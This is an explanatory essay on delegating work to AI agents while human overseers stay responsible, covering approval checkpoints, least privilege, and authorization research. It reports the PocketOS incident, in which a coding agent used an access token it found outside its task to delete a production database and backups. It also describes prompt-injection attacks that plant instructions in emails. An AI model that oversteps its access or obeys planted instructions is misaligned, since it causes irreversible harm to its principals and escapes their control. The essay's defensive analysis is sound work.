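# How much to delegate to AI agents if their human overseers are to stay responsible

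## What is handed over to an agent, and what responsibility requires

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools over many steps to reach a goal someone has set. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can search a company's files, run code, send messages and make payments for hours while nobody watches. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An overseer is anyone whose job is to watch the agent and step in if needed. In a small firm, the principal and the overseer are often the same person.

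The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for businesses from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, holds the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them accountable for what the agents do. But IMDA concedes that at scale it becomes impractical for people to continuously oversee everything agents do. A principal therefore has to decide how much to hand over, and past some point no person can foresee, follow or stop the agent well enough to be fairly blamed for what it does. That point depends on what the principal hands over and on the conditions a person must meet to be responsible.

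### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop in which a model plans a step, acts, checks the result and adjusts the plan, until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Anthropic's policy paper *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates this with receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive to find out what the cap is. Agents are useful because they can find steps like this that nobody specified beforehand, but this also means that whoever delegates the task cannot list in advance everything the agent will do.

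The model does the planning. Instructions written in ordinary language give the agent its role and its rules, such as never submitting an expense without confirmation. Tools let it act on other systems; without them it could read the receipt but not file it. Memory keeps information from earlier steps or sessions. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use, on which data, and whether it must ask first. In Anthropic's applications, a user can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". "Needs approval" produces a permission prompt, a request that a person allow one action before the agent takes it. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whatever it concludes, whereas an agent that has permission but is instructed to leave the files alone has to read the instruction correctly every time.

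IMDA separates the range of actions open to an agent, which it calls action-space, from the agent's freedom to choose among them, which it calls autonomy. Tools and permissions fix the range. Instructions and the degree of human involvement fix the freedom. The two can vary independently, as IMDA shows with a software engineering agent:

- With a small range and little freedom, the agent sees lists of files but needs approval to read any one of them.
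- With a small range and more freedom, it searches and reads whatever it likes to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything.
- With a large range and little freedom, it can browse the web and modify files, but only by a fixed procedure or with a person approving each step.
- With a large range and much freedom, it browses, writes code, tests it and puts it into service by itself.

The degree of human involvement also varies. A person may approve every action, only significant ones such as writing to a database, or only critical ones such as deleting it. At the lowest level of involvement, the person only observes and perhaps audits the record afterwards. An agent that can only read files may surprise its principal often but do little damage, apart from leaking what it reads. One that can change anything but follows a fixed procedure should rarely surprise its principal, but could do great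 damage when it does.

### The storage case and four measures of scope

In an invented example, the storage case, an engineer is told to cut her company's cloud storage bill and asks an agent to remove data that nobody uses. Before the agent starts, she has to choose, knowingly or not, what it may touch and how much to leave to its judgment.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job. They describe delegated tasks along many axes, including duration, access to data, how precisely the delegator specifies the objective, how hard the result is to check and whether anyone can undo it. Four measures cover most of what the engineer has to decide, and together they make up the scope of delegation, meaning what an agent has been given.

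| Measure | What it covers | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The actions the agent may take, and on which data | List and delete files in one folder | Full administrator rights |
| Task breadth | How much of the goal the agent must interpret for itself | Delete these named files | "Cut costs" |
| Running time | How long the agent works unattended | Thirty minutes | Overnight |
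| Environmental reach | The systems, data and people its actions can affect, directly or through other systems | A test copy | Live data and backups |

The engineer can set each of these separately. She might name the exact files but, in her haste, let the agent work under her own administrator account, which gives it wide permissions for a narrow task. Environmental reach is probably the easiest to misjudge, because it depends on connections that permission screens don't show. For example, if the billing program reads a folder every night, an agent with permission to delete files in just that one folder can affect the company's invoices and the customers who receive them.

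Something close to the storage case happened in April 2026. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all the backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, where software is tested away from live customers, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which required an access token, a key that lets one program command another. According to Alger (2026), in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*, the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. The company had intended the token for one limited function, but Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after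 acting autonomously* reports that it carried broad permissions at the firm's cloud provider.

On paper, the task was narrow and the environment was safe, but the agent's real permissions and reach were both very wide. For the purposes of responsibility, scope has to mean what an agent can actually access, and a principal may be quite wrong about that.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish the meanings of "responsible". Karin Boxer analyzes the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts found him criminally responsible for negligence and legally responsible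 for the loss of life and property. Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths.

Suppose the engineer's agent deletes an archive that looks abandoned but that the finance department needs for an audit. Anything that helps bring about a loss is causally responsible for it, whether it is a person, a storm or software. The agent and the engineer who started it are therefore both causally responsible, but this settles little about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. Although they clearly caused it, their blameworthiness is open to doubt.

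Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position or an assignment. Hart's best guess, which Boxer accepts, was that people reserve the word for fairly complex duties that need care over a long period, and do not use it for simple one-off orders. The engineer has this kind of responsibility for the company's data before anything goes wrong, and she keeps it after she hands the deleting to an agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) base their account of oversight on role responsibility in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that a principal has a duty to guard against the harms an agent may do. She meets it by setting the agent's purposes, its limits and the conditions under which it must hand back to a person, and then by inspecting the results and revising. After a harm, the question is whether those arrangements were adequate to her role. She must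 be able to explain and justify them even if she was not at fault, which Baum and colleagues call answerability and distinguish from blame.

Legal responsibility is liability to be punished or to pay compensation. The law can require someone to pay compensation even if they did nothing blameworthy. Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters for blame, is more demanding because it depends on what the person could do and what they knew.

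### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that the person could have affected the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were bringing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If John took the button for a light switch, blaming him seems wrong, but much less so if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a conspicuous sign above the button.

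Two disagreements about this condition matter for agents. The first is about how much a person must foresee. Some philosophers think John must have foreseen that Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough that he foresaw that somebody might get hurt. An engineer who gives an agent administrator rights for the night cannot say which data it will destroy, but she can easily see that it might destroy something valuable. Her ignorance excuses her on the first view but not on the second. The second disagreement is about ignorance that is a person's own fault. On one influential argument, John is to blame for not knowing what the button did only if he realised, when he skipped the sign, that skipping it was wrong and might leave him ignorant. Few people who fail to check something realise this, so the argument would rule out much ordinary blame. Its opponents answer that it is enough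 if the person was capable of finding out. Anyone who says that a principal "should have known" what a token could do is relying on the opponents' view.

The control condition is easier to state, and it depends heavily on timing. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible. A principal has more control than the technician, because she can set the scope of a run before it starts, stop it while it is under way, and sometimes repair the damage afterwards. The four measures of scope affect these opportunities in different ways, and they also affect her knowledge.

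Permissions let the engineer exercise most of her control before the run. If the agent can delete files in only one folder, she has already ruled out losses elsewhere, and this limit holds whether or not she is watching. If the agent has administrator rights, she has ruled out nothing and must rely on stopping it in time. She also knows less about what could go wrong, because she can read through one folder in advance, but nobody can list everything an administrator account might do. That does not necessarily make her less to blame, since administrator rights are so obviously dangerous that she has more reason to expect some serious loss, even if she has no idea which.

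The breadth of a task mainly affects how much the overseer knows. An engineer who lists the files to delete knows what she has ordered, and if one of them turns out to matter, the misjudgement was hers. If she writes "cut costs", the agent decides which files count as unused, and perhaps also whether to compress files, move them to cheaper storage or cancel a backup service. She may learn which of these it chose only from the next bill. She also gives up some control because she no longer makes these choices herself, though she would regain part of it if the agent submitted a plan for her approval.

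An overseer's control depends on how much the agent can do between one human check and the next, and running time is only a rough proxy for that. During an overnight run, an engineer has no control because she is asleep when the agent makes the wrong deletion. But PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a thirty-minute limit would have made no difference. Long runs also make it harder for the overseer to know what the agent is doing, since errors build on each other. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps to order far too much stock, or too little. Sometimes no single step is wrong. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour and declines meetings for her. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week they fall mostly on students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She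 could read any one refusal without noticing the pattern.

An agent's environmental reach determines whether its overseer can still control the outcome after it acts. An engineer loses some time if an agent wipes a test copy, but if it wipes live data and the backups, she cannot restore what it deleted. Only the control she had beforehand could have prevented that loss. She is also likely to know least about the agent's reach, because its actions affect systems that other people built and maintain. IMDA points out that the possible outcomes are even harder to test for when agents act across organisational boundaries.

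The principal chooses all four settings before the run, while she still has full control. Whether that is enough to justify blaming her for what follows is disputed.

### Blame with no taker, and blame on the wrong person

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for it. Matthias introduced the term for machines that keep learning while in use, and so change the rules they act by. The manufacturer cannot predict what such a machine will do and the operator cannot control it, so he argues that neither can justly be held responsible for the result.

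A moral crumple zone is a position in which a person takes the blame for a system they could not really control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver, but here the human protects the technology's reputation. One of its cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator for the cooling water level in a vital tank, so the operators inferred it from a misleading reading elsewhere. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error.

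### Five views on where the limits belong

Common practice in human oversight suggests that a person should approve every consequential action before the agent takes it, so that someone knows about each action and can refuse it. Security engineers prefer fixed limits, giving the agent only the access its current task needs and running it in an isolated environment. In military mission command, a superior states the purpose and the desired result and leaves the method to subordinates. Some would give agents wide freedom on similar terms. A fourth view, from private law, is to let principals delegate as much as they like and make them pay for any resulting harm. Under public law, some powers cannot be delegated at all, however well the agent would use them.

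## The case for human approval of every consequential action

Suppose the engineer's agent stops before each deletion and shows her what it is about to remove. If she approves, she knew about the deletion and could have refused it. The control and knowledge conditions require little more than that, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for the result. Nobody has to work out what she should have foreseen the evening before, or whether she could have reached a stop button in time. On this view, a principal can delegate as much work as they like, provided the agent submits every consequential action to a person for approval, in pieces small enough to judge.

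Approval also keeps an agent from acting too fast for people to intervene. Nobody watching could have stepped in during the PocketOS deletion, but an agent that needs approval has to wait for its approver, the person who authorises its actions. Each answer leaves a record of who decided, which makes a responsibility gap less likely.

All this assumes that the approver understands the request and is free to refuse it. A prompt that reads "Delete volume 7f3a?" gives the engineer control but very little knowledge. So how well approval works depends on what the agent shows her and when.

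### Forms of approval

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent and a case study in IMDA's framework, reads files without asking by default but needs permission to edit them, run commands or fetch anything from the internet. Permission to edit lasts for one session, but permission to run a command is permanent for that command or project. When the agent proposes a complicated command, the user also gets a plain-language explanation. For a database backup, the explanation covers where the copy will go and confirms that the original will not change.

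Permanent permissions save a lot of clicking, but they weaken the argument for approval. An engineer who allowed a command in March has not seen what the agent does with it in June. Tencent partly addresses this by asking for approval again if a command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, for instance because it has a second instruction added at the end.

A checkpoint is a predefined point where the agent must stop for human approval. IMDA recommends checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also recommends them when an agent does something unusual, like choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

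Users can add their own thresholds, so that the agent asks before any purchase above a certain amount. The agent can still make any number of smaller purchases without asking. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, avoids this problem by capping the total its payroll agent can transfer. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything above it.

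An approver can also review a whole plan before the agent starts. IMDA suggests letting people edit the plan, which may be more productive than a yes or no. A plan can show what is hard to see from separate prompts, such as how much the agent intends to delete in total. But the agent may find that it needs steps the plan didn't include. If the engineer approves "find unused data, then delete it", she still doesn't know which data the agent will judge to be unused, so she would have to approve that list as well.

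### Levels of human involvement

The people who build and deploy an agent decide how often it stops to consult its user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

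*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses the running example of a user who wants a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans and runs the project, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises documents on request. As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the agent, edits its plan directly and can take over at any time. As a consultant, the user comments on the plan and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over.

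IMDA draws on this essay but uses four levels, which would look like this in the storage case:

| Level | When the agent needs approval | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | Approves each file the agent opens, moves or deletes |
| Agent and human collaborate | Before significant steps | Approves each change to stored data, and can take over at any time |
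| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures | Approves permanent deletions |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never | Reads the log the next morning |

Defenders of approval reject the last level for anything consequential. The choice among the other levels is a trade-off, because the less often an agent asks, the more context each request needs. An engineer who has spent an hour working alongside the agent probably understands its requests better than one it interrupts once an afternoon. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. They would widen an agent's scope only where there is evidence for several safeguards, including ways to detect its failures and recover from them safely.

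### What European law asks of overseers

The EU AI Act regulates human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, policing and border control. *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers because it neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

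*Article 26*, in the same edition, requires organisations that use a system ("deployers") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

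Neither article requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 mostly requires that overseers be able to intervene, which they can do without approving actions in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

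The two articles do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for those tied to regulated products, such as safety components. Systems already in use by then mostly fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

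The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent has to meet the high-risk requirements only if its intended purpose makes it a high-risk system. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a human is involved, and linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. The engineer's storage agent is probably not high-risk. But the law firm Hogan Lovells points out that general-purpose agents could be, if their documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

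### The cost of asking

If an agent takes 400 actions in an hour and a person needs 15 seconds to judge each one, reviewing that hour takes 100 minutes, so one person can't keep up. The engineer might do better to clean up the storage herself. Constant requests also wear people down, and IMDA warns of both alert fatigue and automation bias. How many dangerous actions approvers catch is an empirical question.

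Defenders of approval reply that most of these actions do not matter. If only eight of the 400 are consequential, the engineer can spend three minutes on each and finish in 24 minutes. This is a good reply, but it works only if someone can tell which eight are consequential.

### Deciding what is consequential

IMDA's framework, updated to version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, assesses risk by how bad an error would be and how likely it is. The damage depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, and whether it can change things or only read them. It also depends on whether the changes can be undone, which is easy for a rescheduled meeting but impossible for an email sent to a customer. Errors are more likely if the agent plans its own work, the task is complex, the agent reads untrusted material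 such as web pages, or several agents interact. Using an outside supplier's agent adds to the risk because the organisation may see and control less of what it does.

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, used similar factors to set a rule for the agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before the agent went live, the company scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

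| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Mapping corrections, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

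This spares the engineers most of the tickets and keeps the agent away from the most dangerous ones. But the tiers can be hard to tell apart. The agent handles access requests automatically and is barred from changing permissions, though granting access often means changing someone's permissions. Dayos considers every Tier 1 action reversible, but withdrawing an employee's access does not undo the disclosure of a salary file they have already read. The company presumably means only routine access, in which case someone has to recognise which requests are routine. People sorted the ticket types, but the agent judges how urgent and complex each new ticket is. If it mistakes a dangerous ticket for a routine one, no engineer sees the action beforehand.

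Dayos's question about whether review is realistic is also awkward for defenders of approval. If nobody can properly review an action, a company might take that as a reason to automate it or to forbid it. Anyone who bases responsibility on approval has to forbid it, because otherwise nobody would judge the actions that are hardest to judge.

Even a careful list of actions that need approval can miss steps that look harmless. Under CodeBuddy's default rules, the PocketOS agent could have opened the file that held the access token without asking for approval. The deletion command would have required approval unless the user had already permanently allowed it. But an approver who believed the agent was working in a staging environment might well have said yes. Small actions can also have a large combined effect, and the research leader whose agent declined meetings would probably have approved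 each refusal individually.

One response is to list everything an agent can do to the outside world. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats an exhaustive inventory of these actions as the provider's foundational compliance task. Because agents also come up with actions that nobody listed, IMDA suggests denying by default any new kind of action without an approval policy, and doing the same when the human supervisor is unreachable. An action then counts as consequential until someone decides otherwise. This is the most defensible version of the view, though it brings back some of the burden. Whoever writes the list also shares responsibility with the approver, because they decide which actions the approver never sees.

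The agent must also be unable to skip the approval request. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Approval therefore relies partly on the access limits that security engineers favour.

### Checking the approvers

IMDA advises organisations to audit their approvers as well as their agents. One indicator is the override rate, or how often people reject or modify what an agent proposes. A low rate may mean approvers are rubber-stamping proposals. Very short response times may also point to fatigue or automation bias, and an approver whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's deserves a closer look.

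These figures are useful warnings, but they are hard to interpret on their own. An override rate of one per cent might mean that the approvers have stopped reading, or that the agent is nearly always right. To tell which, an auditor would have to check the approved requests for any that a careful person would have refused. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification before the approver answers, which takes longer than a click and gives the auditor something to examine.

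Approvers also need to know the field. IMDA gives the example of people who "vibe code", building software by describing what they want to an agent. They may lack the expertise to review the code, which leaves them able to refuse it but with little basis for doing so.

### What the engineer would do

On this view, the engineer could let the agent search the company's storage overnight, but not delete anything. In the morning it would give her a plan and a list of data it considers unused, with the size, the owner, the date of last use and any programs that read it. She would strike out anything she knew was important and approve the rest in batches small enough to check, perhaps one project at a time. The agent could move files to cheaper storage without asking, since she can move them back, but only if no other program depends on where they are. Permanent deletion would always need her approval,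 and the backups would be off limits.

The finance department's archive is a harder case because it looks abandoned, and would look the same in a permission prompt. The engineer could refuse to delete it, but she couldn't tell from the prompt that finance needs it for an audit. The request should therefore go to someone in finance, and if nobody answers, the archive should stay where it is.

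## The case for fixed limits: minimum permissions and sandboxes

Approval only works if the engineer judges every request well. Security engineers would rather she made one careful decision before the run, setting limits that the agent cannot exceed. She is then responsible for where she set them. If the agent has no access to the backups, it can't delete them, even if she would have missed that request among forty others.

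The engineer who sets limits for an agent has to understand the worst that could happen inside them, which is often easier than understanding each action, as an approver must. She can't predict which files an agent with delete rights over one folder will remove, but she can ask whether the company could tolerate losing the whole folder. If it couldn't and she granted the rights anyway, it is reasonable to blame her for the loss, even if she was asleep when the agent deleted the files.

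### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The idea of minimum permissions is much older than AI agents. One of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is least privilege, which means that a program or user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to check if someone misuses a privilege.

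Two of the other principles make least privilege workable. "Fail-safe defaults" means a program has no access until someone grants it. If that person forgets a permission the program needs, the program stops working and somebody complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed. "Complete mediation" means the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder also define a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is "thus the unit of accountability". If an agent works under the engineer's own account, its deletions look like hers in the records. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and a narrowly defined role may gain access to more sensitive data than anyone intended.

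*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example of what goes wrong. About eleven years earlier, the timesharing company Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

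The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy doesn't blame the code that wrote the output, which was correct until the staff added the licence. His solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises a program to write to it. Users would then have to supply a capability for the output file, which they couldn't do for a file they had no right to change.

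An agent that reads its owner's email is in much the same position as the compiler. A stranger can email it an instruction to forward the whole inbox to another address, and the agent may obey, using its owner's access. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe it as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted text is acted on with the authority of the human at the top of the chain. They conclude that a system should check authority at each tool call. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise lists relying on the agent's own judgement, with no independent check, as a common mistake. The mistake seems widespread. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. The audit found that these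 frameworks control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorise each use of them.

### Why agents strain the rule

Companies can often give employees more access than they need without harm. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, point out that people understand that being able to do something doesn't mean they are allowed to. Without explicit controls, an automated system is limited only by what it can do. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, adds that employers can question and sanction a colleague, and that colleagues tend to say when they are unsure. An agent sounds about equally confident whether or not it has good grounds, and anyone who can influence what it reads may be able to steer it.

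Agents need tighter permissions than people do, but those permissions are harder to work out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed program to check. If a user tells it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, it needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent still needs to read the page but no longer needs to write. Wiping its memory between the two tasks would be secure but would lose useful context. Keeping the memory means working out the new permissions while the agent's context contains text that a stranger may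 have planted.

Companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials that covers every tool its role might ever need, according to Noyan in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. This is easy, but it gives the agent excess access. The same problem is common in shared components. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 real skills, which are add-ons that teach agents particular jobs, and confirmed that 6,590 of them, almost one in ten, were over-privileged.

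Another approach is to start with no permissions and add them as the agent needs them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it and asks the user to grant any that are missing. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models found the best set only 70–83% of the time and open-source models only 20–34%. MiniScope made agents 1–6% slower. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked the user for confirmation at rates of 18% to 60%, depending on the kind of user.

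But there may not be a single smallest set of permissions. The storage agent could find unused data by reading either the files or the logs of who opened them. The files may contain salaries, and the logs show what the engineer's colleagues have been doing. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse. MiniScope makes such choices with a cost model, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. The engineer is also responsible for that choice if she knows the software has made it for her.

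### Where to cut access

An engineer can restrict an agent at several levels, from whole tools down to what it passes on to helpers.

| Level | What she decides | In the storage case |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent has at all | A file tool but no email |
| Calls | Which operations it may perform | List and move, but not delete |
| Arguments | The details of each operation | Move files only from one folder, to one archive |
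| Data | What it may read, and where that may go | Sizes and dates, but not contents |
| Sub-agents | What it may pass on to other agents | A helper that can only list files |

Removing whole tools from an agent is simple and hard to get around. Noyan points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly it reasons. But an agent that has to archive some files needs a tool that could archive all of them, so the engineer either forbids useful work or permits too much. Rules about which arguments the tool accepts solve this, but the engineer then has more rules to write and get right.

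Data is the hardest level to limit, because restricting what an agent can read doesn't control what happens to the information afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder described controlling its later use as putting strings on information, like the "Top Secret" stamp on a document, and noted that computer systems that could do this were rare and incomplete. The engineer doesn't need such controls on file contents if the storage agent never sees them.

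### Access that runs out

Agents also tend to keep permissions after the job that required them is finished. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between two easily confused properties, authorising each action correctly and keeping privileges to a minimum over the whole life of an agent. A system can check every call and still leave an agent with access it no longer needs. If the access token in the PocketOS case had expired, it would not have worked when the agent found it.

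With just-in-time access, the agent receives a credential when it needs one for a particular purpose and loses it soon afterwards. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes attaching conditions to each delegation, such as a ten-second expiry or a restriction to the company network. The system checks these conditions whenever the agent acts. The paper contrasts this with ordinary access tokens, whose contents stay fixed after issue even if circumstances change.

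Withdrawing access early is difficult because the engineer may cancel a permission while the agent is using it. Stopping a file move halfway, for example, could leave half the files in each place. Bucci and Lu say that someone should decide beforehand whether actions already under way may finish. Expiry also gives little protection against fast damage such as the PocketOS deletion, which even a ten-second permission would have allowed.

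### Rules that tighten by themselves

Since nobody can write new rules by hand for every task, several research systems have a language model draft them and use conventional software to enforce them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Progent handles the request as follows:

1. A language model turns the request into a first set of rules. The agent may search for Alice's email, and Progent blocks everything else.
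2. The email contains a request to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules that would let the agent read email, look up Slack details and post. A solver, a program that can prove logical relations between rules, finds that the new rules permit actions the old ones did not. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
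3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes that it may post only to that name. The solver finds that this only removes permissions, so Progent applies the change without asking.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver identifies an expansion, and an approver can refuse it. Progent blocks the forwarding, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

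The human still decides whether to widen the limits, but the agent's other actions go ahead without her. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, only 6% of rule changes were expansions. On the same test, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0%. On a second test, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

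The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to fool. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resists attacks better, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.5% with Progent, so adding Progent to a current model probably brings a smaller gain in absolute terms. But its enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, which matters to anyone who has to answer for what the agent does.

Progent's protection depends on its rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes writing such rules by hand, and that Progent covers tool calls but not what the agent tells its user. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no extra permission, such as tricking a shopping agent into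 preferring one seller's product.

### The task as the permission

Many online services let users grant access through OAuth, the standard used when someone allows an app to see their calendar. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that OAuth will always give agents too much access, because its permissions cover kinds of operation and not their details. To let an agent send $100 to Bob, the user has to let it make transfers in general, and the bank never learns the intended amount or recipient. A $500 spending cap doesn't fix this, because an agent asked to pay $100 could still pay $499.

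PAuth is a proposed system in which the user's request determines what the agent may do. Suppose the user writes that, if the balance on their Citi credit card is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from their Chase account. The user signs this text so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive the signed text. Each bank has its own language model translate the request into a formula for the calls it should expect. Citi expects a question about the balance, and Chase expects one payment to Citi, equal to a quarter of the balance Citi reports. If Citi reports $1,200, it signs the figure. Chase checks the signature, confirms that $1,200 is over the threshold, divides by four and accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

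Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them. When they worded the tasks precisely, all 100 went through without a question and PAuth stopped all 634 deviations. With the original wording, 71 tasks went through. The other 29 were too vague, such as one that told the agent to add a colleague to the "necessary" chat channels without naming the channels.

These results are impressive for payments, but "stopped" here means that the user gets a question, and a tired user could still say yes. PAuth also relies on the user to review each task carefully before signing it, and each service sees the text. A larger difficulty is that PAuth needs a precise task. No server could turn "remove data that nobody uses" into a formula, because most of the job is working out which data nobody uses. The engineer would have to list the files herself or approve a list the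 agent had made.

### Delegation envelopes

Most real jobs fall somewhere between an exact payment and "cut costs". The principal can't list the right actions, but she can state conditions that every permitted action must meet. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the actions that meet all of them a delegation envelope. They define it as

D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

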